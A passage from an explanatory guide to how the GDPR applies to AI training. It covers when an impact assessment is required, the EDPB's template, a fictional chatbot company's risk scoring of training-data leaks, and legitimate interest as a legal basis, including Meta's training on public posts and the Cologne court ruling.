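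- The combining criterion concerns data from different controllers, or data gathered for different purposes, brought together in ways people wouldn't expect. A crawl puts forum posts, court judgments and wedding announcements in one collection. It does not match up the entries about each person, although a strict assessor could answer that the model may learn those links in training.
- Children, patients, asylum seekers and employees all count as vulnerable. An open crawl will almost certainly include posts by children. The nurse is an employee, but her weak position is towards her employer, not the AI company.
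- For innovative use, the CNIL distinguishes techniques that people have tested in real conditions for several years from newer ones, such as deep learning, whose risks they still understand poorly. In June 2024 this put language models on the innovative side. By December 2026 a developer can say that its basic method has been in commercial use for years. A strict assessor can reply that long use is not the same as understanding.
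- The criterion about exercising a right mainly concerns cases such as a bank that screens out loan applicants. But the nurse may find it impossible to have her data erased from a trained model, and an assessor could count that too.

For the maths run, most of the disagreement is about personal data that may be in the model's weights. If the model has memorised someone's diagnosis or a child's address, the run processes that data too. Whether this processing is large-scale depends on whether the assessor counts everyone in the original crawl or only the people whose details someone could extract. The technique may be newer than training on web text, which would make the innovation criterion easier to meet.

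Developers have made models much better at mathematics and programming by training them on problems with checkable answers. A training run on such problems may therefore change a model's abilities more than a run on another batch of forum posts would, even though it scores lower. None of the nine criteria measures a model's abilities, unless an assessor treats new abilities as a new risk to people's rights.

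### National lists and guidance on AI

The criteria matter less where a national regulator has already decided whether a type of processing needs an assessment. Under Article 35(4), each regulator must publish a list of processing that needs one, and it may also publish a list of processing that doesn't. It must send its lists to the EDPB, and coordinate them with other regulators first if they cover, for example, goods or services offered in several member states. Many regulators have also issued more specific guidance in their own languages on matters of national concern, according to PANELFIT's *In what cases must I carry out a DPIA?*.

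The Irish list, first published in 2018, includes obtaining personal data indirectly without meeting the GDPR's transparency requirements, even if the controller relies on an exemption because informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. Companies that scrape the web usually do this. The German authorities' joint list from the same year explicitly includes using AI to steer interactions with people or to evaluate them, and gives AI customer support as an example. The French list covers several kinds of profiling and automated decision-making that may use AI.

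The CNIL has also written guidance specifically on developing AI. It tells developers to presume that they need an assessment if they meet two of the nine criteria, and singles out five as particularly relevant: sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people, combined datasets and innovative use. A developer that meets several criteria can still go without an assessment if it can show with sufficient certainty that it isn't exposing people to high risks. One that meets fewer than two still needs an assessment if there are significant risks, such as a data breach or discrimination.

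The CNIL presumes that developers need an impact assessment for any system that the AI Act classes as high-risk if developing or deploying it involves personal data. It also considers an assessment necessary in most cases for general-purpose models that use personal data, because nobody can list all their uses in advance. Those uses could harm people in the training data, and also people who were never in it, such as someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime.

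Unlike the reasons in the table, this one rests on what people may do with the model later. It makes little difference to the Dublin company, which meets two criteria even on a lenient count. It matters more to a developer that trains a general-purpose model on licensed books and carefully filtered text. Such a developer might argue that it meets fewer than two criteria, but it would have trouble claiming to know every use of the model. Still, this is one regulator's guidance, and "most cases" allows exceptions. The UK's data protection authority, which applies a law similar to the GDPR, goes further, advising that organisations will need an assessment in the vast majority of cases in which they use AI to process personal data.

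Even if a developer has assessed its product, its customers must still decide whether their own use requires an assessment. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of smart meters. The manufacturer can assess its product and share the results, but the electricity company that installs the meters must still assess its own use. The hospital in Ghent that trains a downloaded model on patients' letters would almost certainly need an assessment, because it uses sensitive data about vulnerable people with a fairly new technique, and probably on a large scale.

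### Before the first download

The controller has to carry out the assessment before processing starts. Collecting personal data counts as processing, so the Dublin company has to assess the project before its crawler copies the first page, which may be a year or more before anyone can use the chatbot.

At that stage the company doesn't know how much the model will memorise or what customers will do with it. Under the guidelines, controllers should begin the assessment as early as they can in the design, even if parts of the project are undecided, and revise it as they learn more. The need to update it later is not a valid reason to put it off. The CNIL similarly accepts that developers can reassess some risks only after adjusting a system under real conditions of use.

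Article 35(11) also requires the controller to check, where necessary and at least when the risk changes, whether it is still processing data in line with its assessment. The controller may change the risk itself, for example by collecting new data or using old data for a new purpose. Outside events can also change it, as when researchers showed in 2023 that they could make ChatGPT emit passages of its training data. This changed the apparent risk to the people in those passages, even though OpenAI had not changed the model. Risk can also fall, so a project that once needed an assessment may no longer need one.

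The maths run needs at least this kind of check. Further training can sometimes bring back text that a model seemed to have forgotten, and a model that reasons better might be better at working out who wrote an anonymous post. If the company finds that neither has happened, it can keep its assessment and record why.

One assessment can also cover several similar operations that pose similar high risks. The guidelines give the example of a railway operator that assesses video surveillance once for all its stations. A developer that releases a new model every few months will want to cover its training runs with a single assessment too. This is reasonable for runs of similar size on similar data, but harder to defend for a much larger model, given the evidence that larger models memorise more.

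### The controller judges first

The company itself counts how many criteria it meets and decides whether the risk is likely to be high, and nobody outside it checks the answer at this point. The Article 29 Working Party recommends doing an assessment in doubtful cases. If a company meets the criteria but concludes that it doesn't need an assessment, the Working Party expects it to record its reasons and include its data protection officer's views. The company doesn't have to send this record to anyone, so a regulator may see it only after something has gone wrong.

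As under the US environmental law, someone has to guess how serious the effects are before any review takes place. The nine criteria reduce the guesswork, since most describe things a company can observe in advance, such as whose data it collects and how much. The company still has an interest in a low count, though. That hardly matters for the web-text model, which meets two criteria on even the most favourable count, but it could decide whether anyone does an assessment for the maths run at all. The main pressure against undercounting is the prospect of a fine, and regulators have investigated AI companies over missing or late assessments.

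### One list for Europe

The Digital Omnibus would not change the high-risk threshold or the three statutory cases. It would replace the national lists with two EU-wide lists, one of processing that needs an assessment and one of processing that doesn't. The national lists would stay valid until the new ones are ready. It would also introduce a common template and method for assessments.

The institutions differ over who should write the lists. Under the Commission's draft, which EDRi reproduces, regulators, acting through the EDPB, would draft the lists and send them to the Commission within nine months of the law starting to apply. The Commission would review them, change them if necessary, and adopt them in an implementing act, a form of EU rule-making in which a committee of member states votes on the text.

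The governments moved this power to the regulators. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, has the EDPB itself establish and publish the lists, the template and the method. The Commission may still adopt the template as an implementing act, but only as the EDPB has established it, and has no such power over the lists. The governments agreed their final position four months after this draft. Their first compromise had already strengthened some of the EDPB's tasks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*.

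Common lists have support even among people who dislike much of the bill. In February 2026, a joint opinion from the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed them, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site, describes the opinion as a whole as conditional support, with firm opposition to some other changes. EDRi also favours more uniform practice, since it could give controllers legal certainty and protect people better. But it wants national regulators to keep responsibility for the lists and coordinate through the EDPB. It argues that giving the Commission the final word would risk politicising technical judgements about risk and weaken the regulators' independence.

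The opposite worry is that regulators will define their own mandate, as Barczentewicz complains they would on pseudonymisation. The argument has some force for assessments too, since a board of regulators might well list too many kinds of processing as needing one. But the stakes are lower, because a broad list would mean more paperwork for controllers the GDPR already covers, while a broad reading of pseudonymisation could bring in organisations that it otherwise wouldn't.

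The proposed lists would also affect whether some controllers must tell people about the use of their data. The Commission's draft would excuse them from doing so unless the processing is likely to create a high risk within the meaning of Article 35. A company that wants the exemption would therefore have another reason to argue that its risks are low.

Neither the Commission's amendment to Article 35 nor the governments' June version specifies how the EDPB's lists should treat training an AI model. If the EDPB lists the development of general-purpose models as processing that needs an assessment, the Dublin company will no longer have to count criteria, and the CNIL's view will in effect apply across the EU. A narrower entry, such as one for models trained on scraped personal data, would leave it as uncertain as it is now whether the maths run needs an assessment. The board would have to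 review its lists at least every three years and could do so sooner. Waiting the full three years may be too slow for AI, since a list written in late 2019 would have been due for review just as ChatGPT appeared.

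## Carrying out the impact assessment

Article 35(7) of the GDPR sets the minimum contents of an impact assessment. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and list the measures it will take to address them. The law leaves the format open, as Rijo (2026) notes in *DPIA*, a guide on the marketing news site PPC Land.

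The EDPB's March 2026 template, which the board presented a month later in *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), provides a common format for the assessment. Controllers don't have to use it, and those that do can still use any method to analyse risk. The national regulators plan to adopt it as their only template or to align their own with it. The EDPB took comments until 9 June and said it would finalise the text afterwards. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so controllers are still working from the March draft.

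Suppose the Dublin company has launched its chatbot and now wants to train the next version on its users' conversations. The chatbot has two million users in the EU and gives 30 million answers a month. Every number in this example is fictional, but a real company would need numbers of the same kind.

### Describing the project

The company first records who is doing the assessment, when it hopes to launch, and what it has left out and why. The omissions deserve careful reading, because if the company covers only the training run and leaves the finished chatbot to another document, it leaves out most of the ways a user's data could reach a stranger.

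The assessment then lists each item of personal data and marks any special category data. This is hard for a chatbot because users can type whatever they like. One user asks for help with a cover letter, another describes a miscarriage, and a third pastes in the disciplinary record of a colleague who may never have used the chatbot. A complete list would include almost every kind of personal data, about both users and the people they mention.

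The company also traces the data from collection to deletion and names the systems that handle it at each stage. This can reveal problems. If users can connect the chatbot to their inboxes, for instance, their conversations will contain other people's emails. Ireland's Data Protection Commission addressed this on 4 December 2026 in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training*. Several companies had planned to train models on data that their AI agents extracted from private messages. The regulator told them that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. The statement is about email and direct messages, so it doesn't settle whether a company may train on ordinary chatbot conversations. But the Dublin company clearly has to exclude anything from a connected inbox.

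### Justifying it

For each purpose, the company names a legal basis and gives its reasons. It will probably rely on legitimate interest, which requires a separate balancing test. For special category data, it also needs one of ten exceptions to the ban on processing it, few of which fit. The user who described her miscarriage did not make it public, and using a chatbot isn't explicit consent to training. Realistically, the company must either ask for that consent or keep such conversations out of the training data.

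The longest part of the template covers compliance with the rest of the GDPR. The company lists what it will do to respect each principle and right, discusses how well each measure will work, and marks each one as planned, partially implemented or implemented. For transparency, a sentence in the privacy policy may not be enough. In June 2024 the Danish regulator considered a public body that wanted to train an AI on the files of people who had applied for a disability supplement. It rejected a website notice as the way to inform them and wanted them told by post or digital mail (Rijo, 2026, *Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI trained on 3,000 student aid files*). A chatbot company can message all its users inside the app, so it would have even less excuse for relying on a web page.

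To show that the processing is necessary, the company needs evidence that training on conversations works and that less intrusive methods would not be enough. Those methods include paying volunteers to chat with the model, using only the conversations of people who opt in, and generating synthetic conversations. The company might reply, perhaps rightly, that volunteers are too well behaved and that real users ask things nobody would think to script. It could test this by training one small model on volunteers' chats and another on real users' chats, then comparing the two.

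Assessing proportionality means comparing the project's effects on people's rights with its benefits, both to the people concerned and to everyone else. The template places this comparison before the analysis of accidents and attacks, so a company that fills it in from top to bottom will weigh the benefits before it has estimated how much data might leak. It would do better to return to the comparison at the end.

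### Risks with and without a fault

The template separates the risks of processing that goes as planned from the risks of malfunctions, mistakes and attacks. In the second category, controllers must consider at least illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to it and its loss. A thief might copy the stored conversations. Someone might tell the chatbot the same lie about a neighbour hundreds of times, hoping that the next model will learn it. The company might lose the list of users who had opted out and then train on their conversations.

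The most distinctive risk of this project is that a model trained on conversations may reproduce part of one when a stranger asks an ordinary question. Because this can happen without a fault or an attacker, the company has to treat it as a risk of the design.

### Estimating the risk

To find out how often this would happen, the company trains a pilot model on the conversations and collects 500,000 of its answers to realistic prompts. Software compares the answers with the training data, and staff check the matches. They find ten answers that reveal something about an identifiable person, or one in 50,000. At 30 million answers a month, the company should expect 600 such answers a month, or 7,200 a year.

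The company then has to turn this into a risk level. The template lets the controller choose the scale, which often has two to five levels, but the controller must explain what the levels mean and which risks it will accept. Suppose the company rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 and multiplies them. It treats scores up to 4 as low, 6 and 8 as medium, and 9 or more as high. It rates the severity of a typical leak at 3, because someone could lose their job if an illness or a quarrel with a manager became known. It reserves 4 for irreversible harm, such as physical injury.

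Likelihood is harder, because the company can count it in two ways:

- It can count how often a leak happens to anyone. On this scale, level 4 means at least once a day, level 3 at least once a month, level 2 at least once a year, and level 1 less often than that. The pilot model would leak about 20 times a day, which is level 4.
- It can estimate the chance that a leak happens to a particular user within a year. Level 1 is a chance below 1 in 1,000, level 2 is up to 1 in 100, level 3 is up to 1 in 10, and level 4 is anything higher. If each leak concerns a different user, the chance is 7,200 in two million, or about 1 in 280. That is level 2.

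The company now adds a filter that removes names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers from the conversations before training. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) recommend filtering scraped data by its syntax, such as the recognisable pattern of a phone number. They also suggest pseudonymising the data, or replacing some or all of it with synthetic data where feasible. The company trains a second pilot model on the filtered conversations, repeats the test and this time finds one revealing answer in 500,000.

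| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing answers expected per month | 600 | 60 |
| Chance per user per year | About 1 in 280 | About 1 in 2,800 |
| Severity | 3 | 3 |
| Likelihood, counting leaks to anyone | 4 | 4 |
| Risk on that count | 12 (high) | 12 (high) |
| Likelihood, counting per user | 2 | 1 |
| Risk on that count | 6 (medium) | 3 (low) |

The filter prevents nine leaks in ten. If the company counts all leaks, the risk is as high as before, because two leaks a day still qualify as daily, and the company must find further measures, consult the regulator or give up the plan. If it counts leaks per user, the risk was never high, and it can launch. Both counts have some merit, since an individual user would mostly want to know their own chances, while a regulator might care more that the chatbot exposes two people every day. But a company that chooses its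 scale after seeing the test results is in effect choosing whether the risk is high. It should settle on a scale before the test and report both counts.

The company could also argue that, with names and addresses removed, the severity of a typical leak falls to 2. That would lower the risk on the first count to 8, which is medium. The argument is partly right, but a filter that looks for names and numbers will miss other identifying details, such as those of a head teacher on a small island who tells the chatbot about a rare illness. Leaks of this kind may be just as harmful as the ones the filter stops.

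The test result after filtering is also less reliable than it appears, because it rests on a single leak. If the true rate were five times as high, at 300 leaks a month, a test of this size would still find at most one leak about one time in 25. The company can get a more reliable estimate fairly cheaply by testing several million answers.

Multiplying severity by likelihood can also understate the risk of rare but severe harm. A woman who has left a violent partner might type her new address into the chatbot to ask about bus routes. If the filter misses the address and the model later reveals it to that partner, the severity is 4. With a likelihood of 1, the score is also 4, which the company treats as low. According to a footnote in the EDPB's template, a risk may be unacceptable however rarely it occurs if the consequences could be extremely serious. A company that multiplies its scores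 therefore needs a rule that overrides the result for such cases.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers that uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Averaging could make a large risk look smaller by combining it with several small ones. Assessors would still have to choose between counting all leaks and counting leaks per user when deciding which level applies.

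The same analysis applies to attacks. Filtering the training data also helps against them, because an attacker who steals the weights cannot extract an address that the company removed before training.

### Advice and decision

The company must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one. The template has space for the officer's opinion and for an explanation of how the company acted on it. For example, the officer might point out that the company tested the filter only in English although half its users write in other languages. The GDPR protects officers from dismissal or penalties for doing their job but does not give them a veto.

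The company must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate". It could survey its users or talk to a consumer organisation, but it has no practical way to consult the colleague whose disciplinary record someone pasted into the chat. If the company consults nobody, it has to explain why in the template.

At the end of the form, the company decides whether to reject the project, approve it, approve it once it has met certain conditions, or consult the regulator. If the company counts leaks per user, it might approve the project on condition that the filter works in every language and that a larger test confirms the result. If it counts all leaks, the remaining risk is high, and the company needs to improve its measures or consult the regulator.

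### Prior consultation

Under Article 36, a controller must consult the regulator before processing begins if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain. This is the closest the GDPR comes to the permits Sweden required in 1973. Member states can also require consultation or authorisation for tasks in the public interest, such as public health, whatever the assessment shows.

The company sends the regulator the assessment and a description of the project's purposes, methods and safeguards. If the regulator thinks the project would break the law, perhaps because the company has underestimated a risk, it must give written advice within eight weeks, which it can extend by six for a complicated project. The regulator can pause this period while it waits for information from the company. It can also use its other powers, including a ban on the processing. If the regulator doesn't respond,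 nothing in Article 36 stops the company from starting, but the lack of a response is not approval, and the regulator can still intervene later.

The weakness of the consultation requirement is that the company's own risk rating determines whether it consults the regulator. If the company rates the remaining risk as high, it may delay its launch by 14 weeks or more, and it gives the regulator a document admitting that the project is high-risk. If it rates the same risk as medium, it avoids both. A company that skips a required consultation risks the same fine as one that skips the assessment, but the regulator would first have to notice the omission and then show that the rating was wrong.

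Outsiders can't easily tell how often AI companies have used the consultation procedure, because the GDPR doesn't require anyone to publish consultations. In Ireland, at least, many AI products have reached the regulator by a less formal route.

### Supervision in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission also supervises companies outside its complaints and formal inquiries. In September 2026 it announced the results of this work on AI (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services, and read thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and other documents. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Most of these contacts ended with the regulator making recommendations.

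The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes supervision as voluntary and compares it to a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out a product under a regulator's eye. The aim is to influence a product's design before it processes anyone's data in the European market. Companies don't always initiate this supervision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* counts 1,222 supervision engagements across all subjects in 2025, of which 498 concerned multinational technology companies. The regulator started 57% and companies 43%.

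AI takes up a growing part of this work. In May, before the report came out, a deputy commissioner said that AI accounted for 25% of the authority's engagement with controllers and that generative AI made up 79% of that share (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report on its approach*). Generative AI was thus about a fifth of the total.

Transparency was a persistent problem, coming up in 72% of decisions by the DPC's supervision function, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*. Some companies said little because people might evade a fraud detection system if they knew how it worked. Others relied on notices that were hard to find or that belonged to features people didn't use. The regulator told companies that they must inform people before processing begins, and that informing them afterwards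 does not make up for failing to do so. The other main subject was companies' use of legitimate interest to justify training. The regulator also says it secured improvements in data minimisation and the protection of children.

LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission in March 2025 that it planned to start training generative AI models on its EU members' data in early November, according to the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). The regulator found problems with transparency, the amount of data, special category data and users under 18. LinkedIn then improved its notices, used fewer types of data from a shorter period, strengthened its measures to exclude minors, and added filters for sensitive material, such as trade union content. Within five months of starting the training, it must also report on how well the safeguards work.

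The regulator had about seven months to examine this plan, twice the 14-week maximum that Article 36 allows when the period is not suspended. It obtained substantial changes without a formal order. But it states that it has "not approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's training and that it only saw no need for further intervention at the time. The regulator can therefore still act later, and LinkedIn's members have no official answer on whether the training is lawful.

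### How good are the assessments?

Most of the Irish regulator's engagements on AI ended in recommendations, so it evidently found something to improve in those projects. The recommendations don't show whether the companies' own assessments had missed the problems or had recorded them and accepted the risk.

Low ratings do not protect a company from a fine. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in one assessment and was still fined under Article 35. Chatbot developers face the same temptation to rate risks low, because they also assess their own projects.

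The club's case is known because a regulator fined the club, so it can't show how good a typical assessment is. A large number of assessments isn't strong evidence of quality either. When the Irish regulator examined supermarkets and convenience stores in 2025, it found that they had carried out 215 assessments in three years, according to its annual report. It also found a privacy policy that lacked required information. One company had based its record of processing on a British template, and the record didn't properly reflect its Irish operations. Some companies failed to produce their records when the regulator first requested them.

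Publishing an impact assessment would let outsiders judge it. The GDPR doesn't require publication, but the Article 29 Working Party encouraged controllers to publish at least a summary, and the EDPB's template includes a box for those that intend to publish. Customers can also publish their own assessments of a developer's product. In December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and colleges, released one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. SURF found high risks and advised its members not to use the product for the time being. A developer that keeps its assessment private may have been just as careful, but its users can't check whether it used the figure of two leaks a day or the 1 in 2,800 chance.

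## Justifying training by legitimate interest

Developers that train on web text nearly always rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis. If the Dublin company relies on it rather than on consent, it doesn't need the nurse in Lyon to agree before it trains on her post. If she doesn't want her post used, she has to find out about the training and object.

### Why developers rarely ask for consent

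Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the controller must be able to prove that it was given. The Dublin company has a copy of the nurse's post but no relationship with her. To ask for her consent, it would have to find her, which means collecting more data about her. It would also need separate consent from the supervisor she named. It would then have to do the same for millions of other people, many of whom posted under nicknames.

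People can also withdraw consent at any time, which is a problem for a developer that can't easily remove their data from a trained model. *No Relief for Data Protection in AI*, from the German legal news site beck-live, gives the same two reasons for avoiding consent. A contract doesn't help either, because it justifies only the processing needed to perform it, and the nurse has no contract with the company.

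The GDPR sets no hierarchy among its legal bases, as the EDPB points out in Opinion 28/2024. But unlike consent, legitimate interest means that a user's post goes into the training data unless she objects. A company that knows its users also has a much weaker practical excuse for not asking them first, since a social network, for example, can show them a yes-or-no question on screen.

### A lawful, precise and real interest

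Under the opinion, regulators check three conditions: the controller must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and people's interests and rights must not override it. The controller must meet all three and document its reasoning.

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly articulated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's three examples are developing a chatbot to assist users, developing a system to detect fraud, and improving threat detection in an information system. A company that keeps scraped text because it may be useful one day would not meet this test. "Developing AI" would probably be too vague, since the EDPB expects a developer to explain what type of model it is building, what the model should do, and whether it plans to sell the model.

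In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to law. The case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' details to sponsors for payment. The condition covers more than data protection law. The EDPB includes copyright among its examples of laws that could make an interest unlawful, so a developer that trained on pirated books might in principle fail at this step, before privacy is considered. Most developers of ordinary chatbots should meet the condition easily.

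### Necessity

The regulator next asks whether the processing will serve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would achieve it. According to the EDPB, processing personal data is not necessary if the developer could also achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data. The amount of data must also be necessary, so a company that shows it needs some forum posts must still justify using all of them.

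The EDPB's opinion doesn't settle how well an alternative must perform to make training on personal data unnecessary. Suppose the Dublin company trains two small models, one on its full crawl and one on licensed books and synthetic conversations. The first scores 91% on a test of everyday French and the second 88% (the figures are invented). The EDPB refers to alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", and on that standard the crawl is necessary. But in a footnote it quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who thought in 2008 that an alternative need only perform adequately. On his standard, 88% might be enough to rule out the crawl. The choice of standard matters a good deal because the gap between such models is likely to narrow as developers get better at producing synthetic text.

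Technical safeguards also help to meet the necessity test, even if they don't make the data anonymous. The developer's relationship with the people concerned affects the assessment too, because a company that deals with them directly may have less intrusive options. In the tennis case, the Court observed that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted their details passed on.

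### Balancing

The balancing test weighs the developer's interest against the effects of the processing on people. The EDPB wants regulators to consider the nature of the data, the context and the further consequences. Financial and location data weigh heavily, although they are not special category data. The scale of the processing and whether it affects children also count. Indiscriminate scraping can make people feel watched and censor themselves. Benefits to the people concerned count in the developer's favour. The test also covers some misuse of the finished model, which is more relevant to frontier risks.

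Reasonable expectations have a central place. The GDPR's preamble asks what a person could expect at the time and in the context of the collection. The EDPB lists the circumstances that bear on this:

- whether the data were public, and what privacy settings the website offered
- whether the person gave the data to the developer directly or has any link with it
- the nature of the service and the possible later uses of the model
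- whether the person knows that the data are online at all

A sentence in a privacy policy does not by itself create an expectation, and even full compliance with the duty to inform people may not be enough to create one. Failure to inform them, however, can count against the developer. The nurse did not post with a chatbot in mind, and her supervisor may not know that the post exists.

If the balance seems to go against the developer, it can add mitigating measures, but these count only if the law does not already require them. The Dublin company cannot count deleting phone numbers it never needed, because the GDPR's principle of data minimisation already requires that. It can count waiting some months between collecting the data and using them, which gives people time to react, or erasing data on request where the law would let it refuse. The EDPB also lists a channel for reporting that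 a model has reproduced someone's data, and media campaigns that tell the public about the training.

Replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones is among the most useful measures listed. The EDPB considers it particularly suitable for language models, which can learn French grammar from a nurse's post whether it carries the nurse's real name or an invented one. It isn't suitable everywhere, because a chatbot should know the names of public figures such as the French president. The developer therefore needs some way to distinguish public figures from private individuals.

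The GDPR assigns no weights to the interests in the balancing test, so nobody can calculate the result. The company that wants to train is the first to weigh them. The Dublin company would have a respectable case for using the post if it replaced names, excluded sensitive forums and offered a working opt-out. It is hard to see how it could defend that use to the regulator otherwise. Regulators should also look at whether the company has published its balancing test.

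### The right to object

A company that relies on legitimate interest must respect the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR. A person who objects has to give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling legitimate grounds that override that person's interests. The right is unconditional only for objections to direct marketing.

The timing of an objection matters even more than the legal standard. Before training, the company can honour an objection by deleting a post from a dataset. Afterwards, it may have to retrain the model or rely on an output filter. The EDPB therefore suggests an unconditional opt-out that people can use before the processing starts, and a list on which they can object to a developer collecting their data from particular sites. But to use the list, people have to tell the developer who they are on those sites,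 so someone who has posted under three nicknames must reveal all three. The list also helps only those who have heard of the developer.

### The draft guidelines on web scraping

The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 apply the same test to scraping for generative AI. They cover private companies that scrape external websites, hire someone else to do so, or reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped. They don't cover brokers who only hold such datasets for others, or a company's use of its own users' data.

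The guidelines distinguish targeted from untargeted scraping. A crawler that collects only pages in Estonian from a list of news sites is more targeted than one that follows every link it finds. The more precisely a developer sets its criteria in advance, the more easily it should be able to defend the amount of data it collects.

The EDPB lists several measures that help in the balancing test, including keeping to freely accessible data, leaving out certain sources by default, making rights easier to exercise, and deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. It also wants developers to avoid websites that clearly oppose scraping. A website can signal its opposition in a robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers should avoid. This protects people indirectly, since the forum's owner, not the nurse, decides what goes in the file.

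To improve accuracy, the draft recommends using reliable sources and timestamps, so that a developer can tell a 2009 report of someone's arrest from a 2011 report of the acquittal. But timestamps in the dataset don't guarantee that the model will distinguish the two reports.

### Sensitive data in scraped text

Scraped text contains a lot of special category data, for which legitimate interest is not enough without an exception to the ban on processing such data. Suppose the nurse's post mentions that her union representative came to the meeting with her employer, and that a colleague was off sick with depression. If the post reveals that she belongs to the union, the exception for data that people have made public themselves may apply to her membership, but it would not cover her colleague's depression.

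A strict reading of the ban on processing sensitive data would make large crawls practically impossible, because any crawl of a few million pages contains at least one sensitive item. In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that one such item is enough for the ban to apply if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when collecting them.

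The EDPB's draft identifies a possible limit on the ban on processing sensitive data, based on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about Google's search engine. The Court held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. According to the EDPB, this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, if the developer has taken measures against collecting and spreading them. Developers must check case by case whether the reasoning applies.

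The analogy with search engines is imperfect. A search engine can remove a link to the post about the colleague within a day without affecting the rest of its index, but a developer can't be as confident of removing the post from a model without affecting the rest. But a search engine shows the post to anyone who types in the colleague's name, whereas a model will probably never reproduce it. A developer has a reasonable argument for relying on legitimate interest if it filters health forums out of its crawl and tests its model for leaks, but not if it takes everything and waits for complaints.

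### Meta's use of public posts

Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts brought the test before a court. In May 2024 the company told European users that it would use their posts, photos and captions to develop AI from 26 June, relying on legitimate interest. noyb filed complaints in eleven European countries. On 14 June Meta paused the plan after discussions with the Irish regulator, which asked the EDPB for its opinion that September.

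In April 2025, after the opinion was published, Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May. It would use public posts and comments by adults and people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant, but not private messages between friends or data from the accounts of under-18s. It notified users, gave them an objection form and promised to honour their objections. On 21 May, the Irish regulator announced that Meta had improved its notices, objection form and safeguards. The regulator required a report by October on how well the measures worked, but did not try to stop the training.

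The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia did try, and applied for an injunction. On 23 May the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused it after a summary examination of the case. The court's reasoning followed the three conditions closely:

- **Interest.** Training AI is a legitimate purpose.
- **Necessity.** Training needs large amounts of data, which Meta could not anonymise reliably and completely. The court saw no equally effective means that would intrude less.
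- **Balancing.** The court acknowledged that the intrusion was serious, since the data included posts about other people, about minors and about sensitive subjects. But Meta would use only data that were already public and that search engines could find. It had announced the plan in 2024, it had told users about it, and they could object or make their posts private. The data would not contain direct identifiers such as names, email addresses or postal addresses.

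The court drew on *GC and Others* in applying the ban on processing sensitive data. It held that users had made information about themselves public, and that for information about other people the ban would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it. The court also rejected a claim under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms, because Meta was not combining individual users' data from its different services.

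Meta's critics had good answers on several of these points. noyb argued that Meta could ask people to opt in. The posts of those who agreed might have been enough, and Meta, unlike the Dublin company, can reach every user through its apps, so the court's finding that Meta couldn't anonymise the posts doesn't answer this objection. noyb also pointed to a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for personalised advertising. In the same judgment, the Court doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing on such a scale when users could not reasonably expect it, particularly if they were children.

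The comparison with advertising is limited because an advertising system profiles a person in order to influence them, while training a language model requires text and benefits little from knowing who wrote it. The point about expectations is stronger. An announcement in 2024 can shape what people expect of their posts from then on, but someone who captioned a holiday photo in 2010 had no such warning. People without accounts never saw a notification in the app, even if a friend had posted about their divorce.

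Four days after the Cologne ruling, Hamburg's data protection authority dropped its plan for urgent proceedings against Meta, preferring a common European approach. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation. It did so because it saw no urgency, so its ruling adds little on whether the training was lawful. The Cologne ruling followed interim proceedings of only a few weeks and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. But it does show how the EDPB's opinion works in practice, since Meta changed its plan to fit the opinion's list of mitigating measures and the court counted those changes in Meta's favour.

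### When the training was unlawful

If a developer fails the balancing test after it has trained a model, the EDPB says regulators can, for example, impose fines, temporarily limit processing or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is not possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate. Regulators can consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, what the remedy would cost and whether retraining would fix the problem.

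The EDPB sets out three scenarios for the later use of an unlawfully trained model. They depend on whether the model still contains personal data, which the anonymity test assesses, and on who uses the model.

| Who uses the model | Does it contain personal data? | What the unlawful training means |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Regulators decide case by case. An order to delete the data also prevents their later use, and the earlier breach counts against the developer if it relies on legitimate interest again. |
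| Another company | Yes | Regulators examine both companies, and look at whether the second one checked how the developer had trained the model. |
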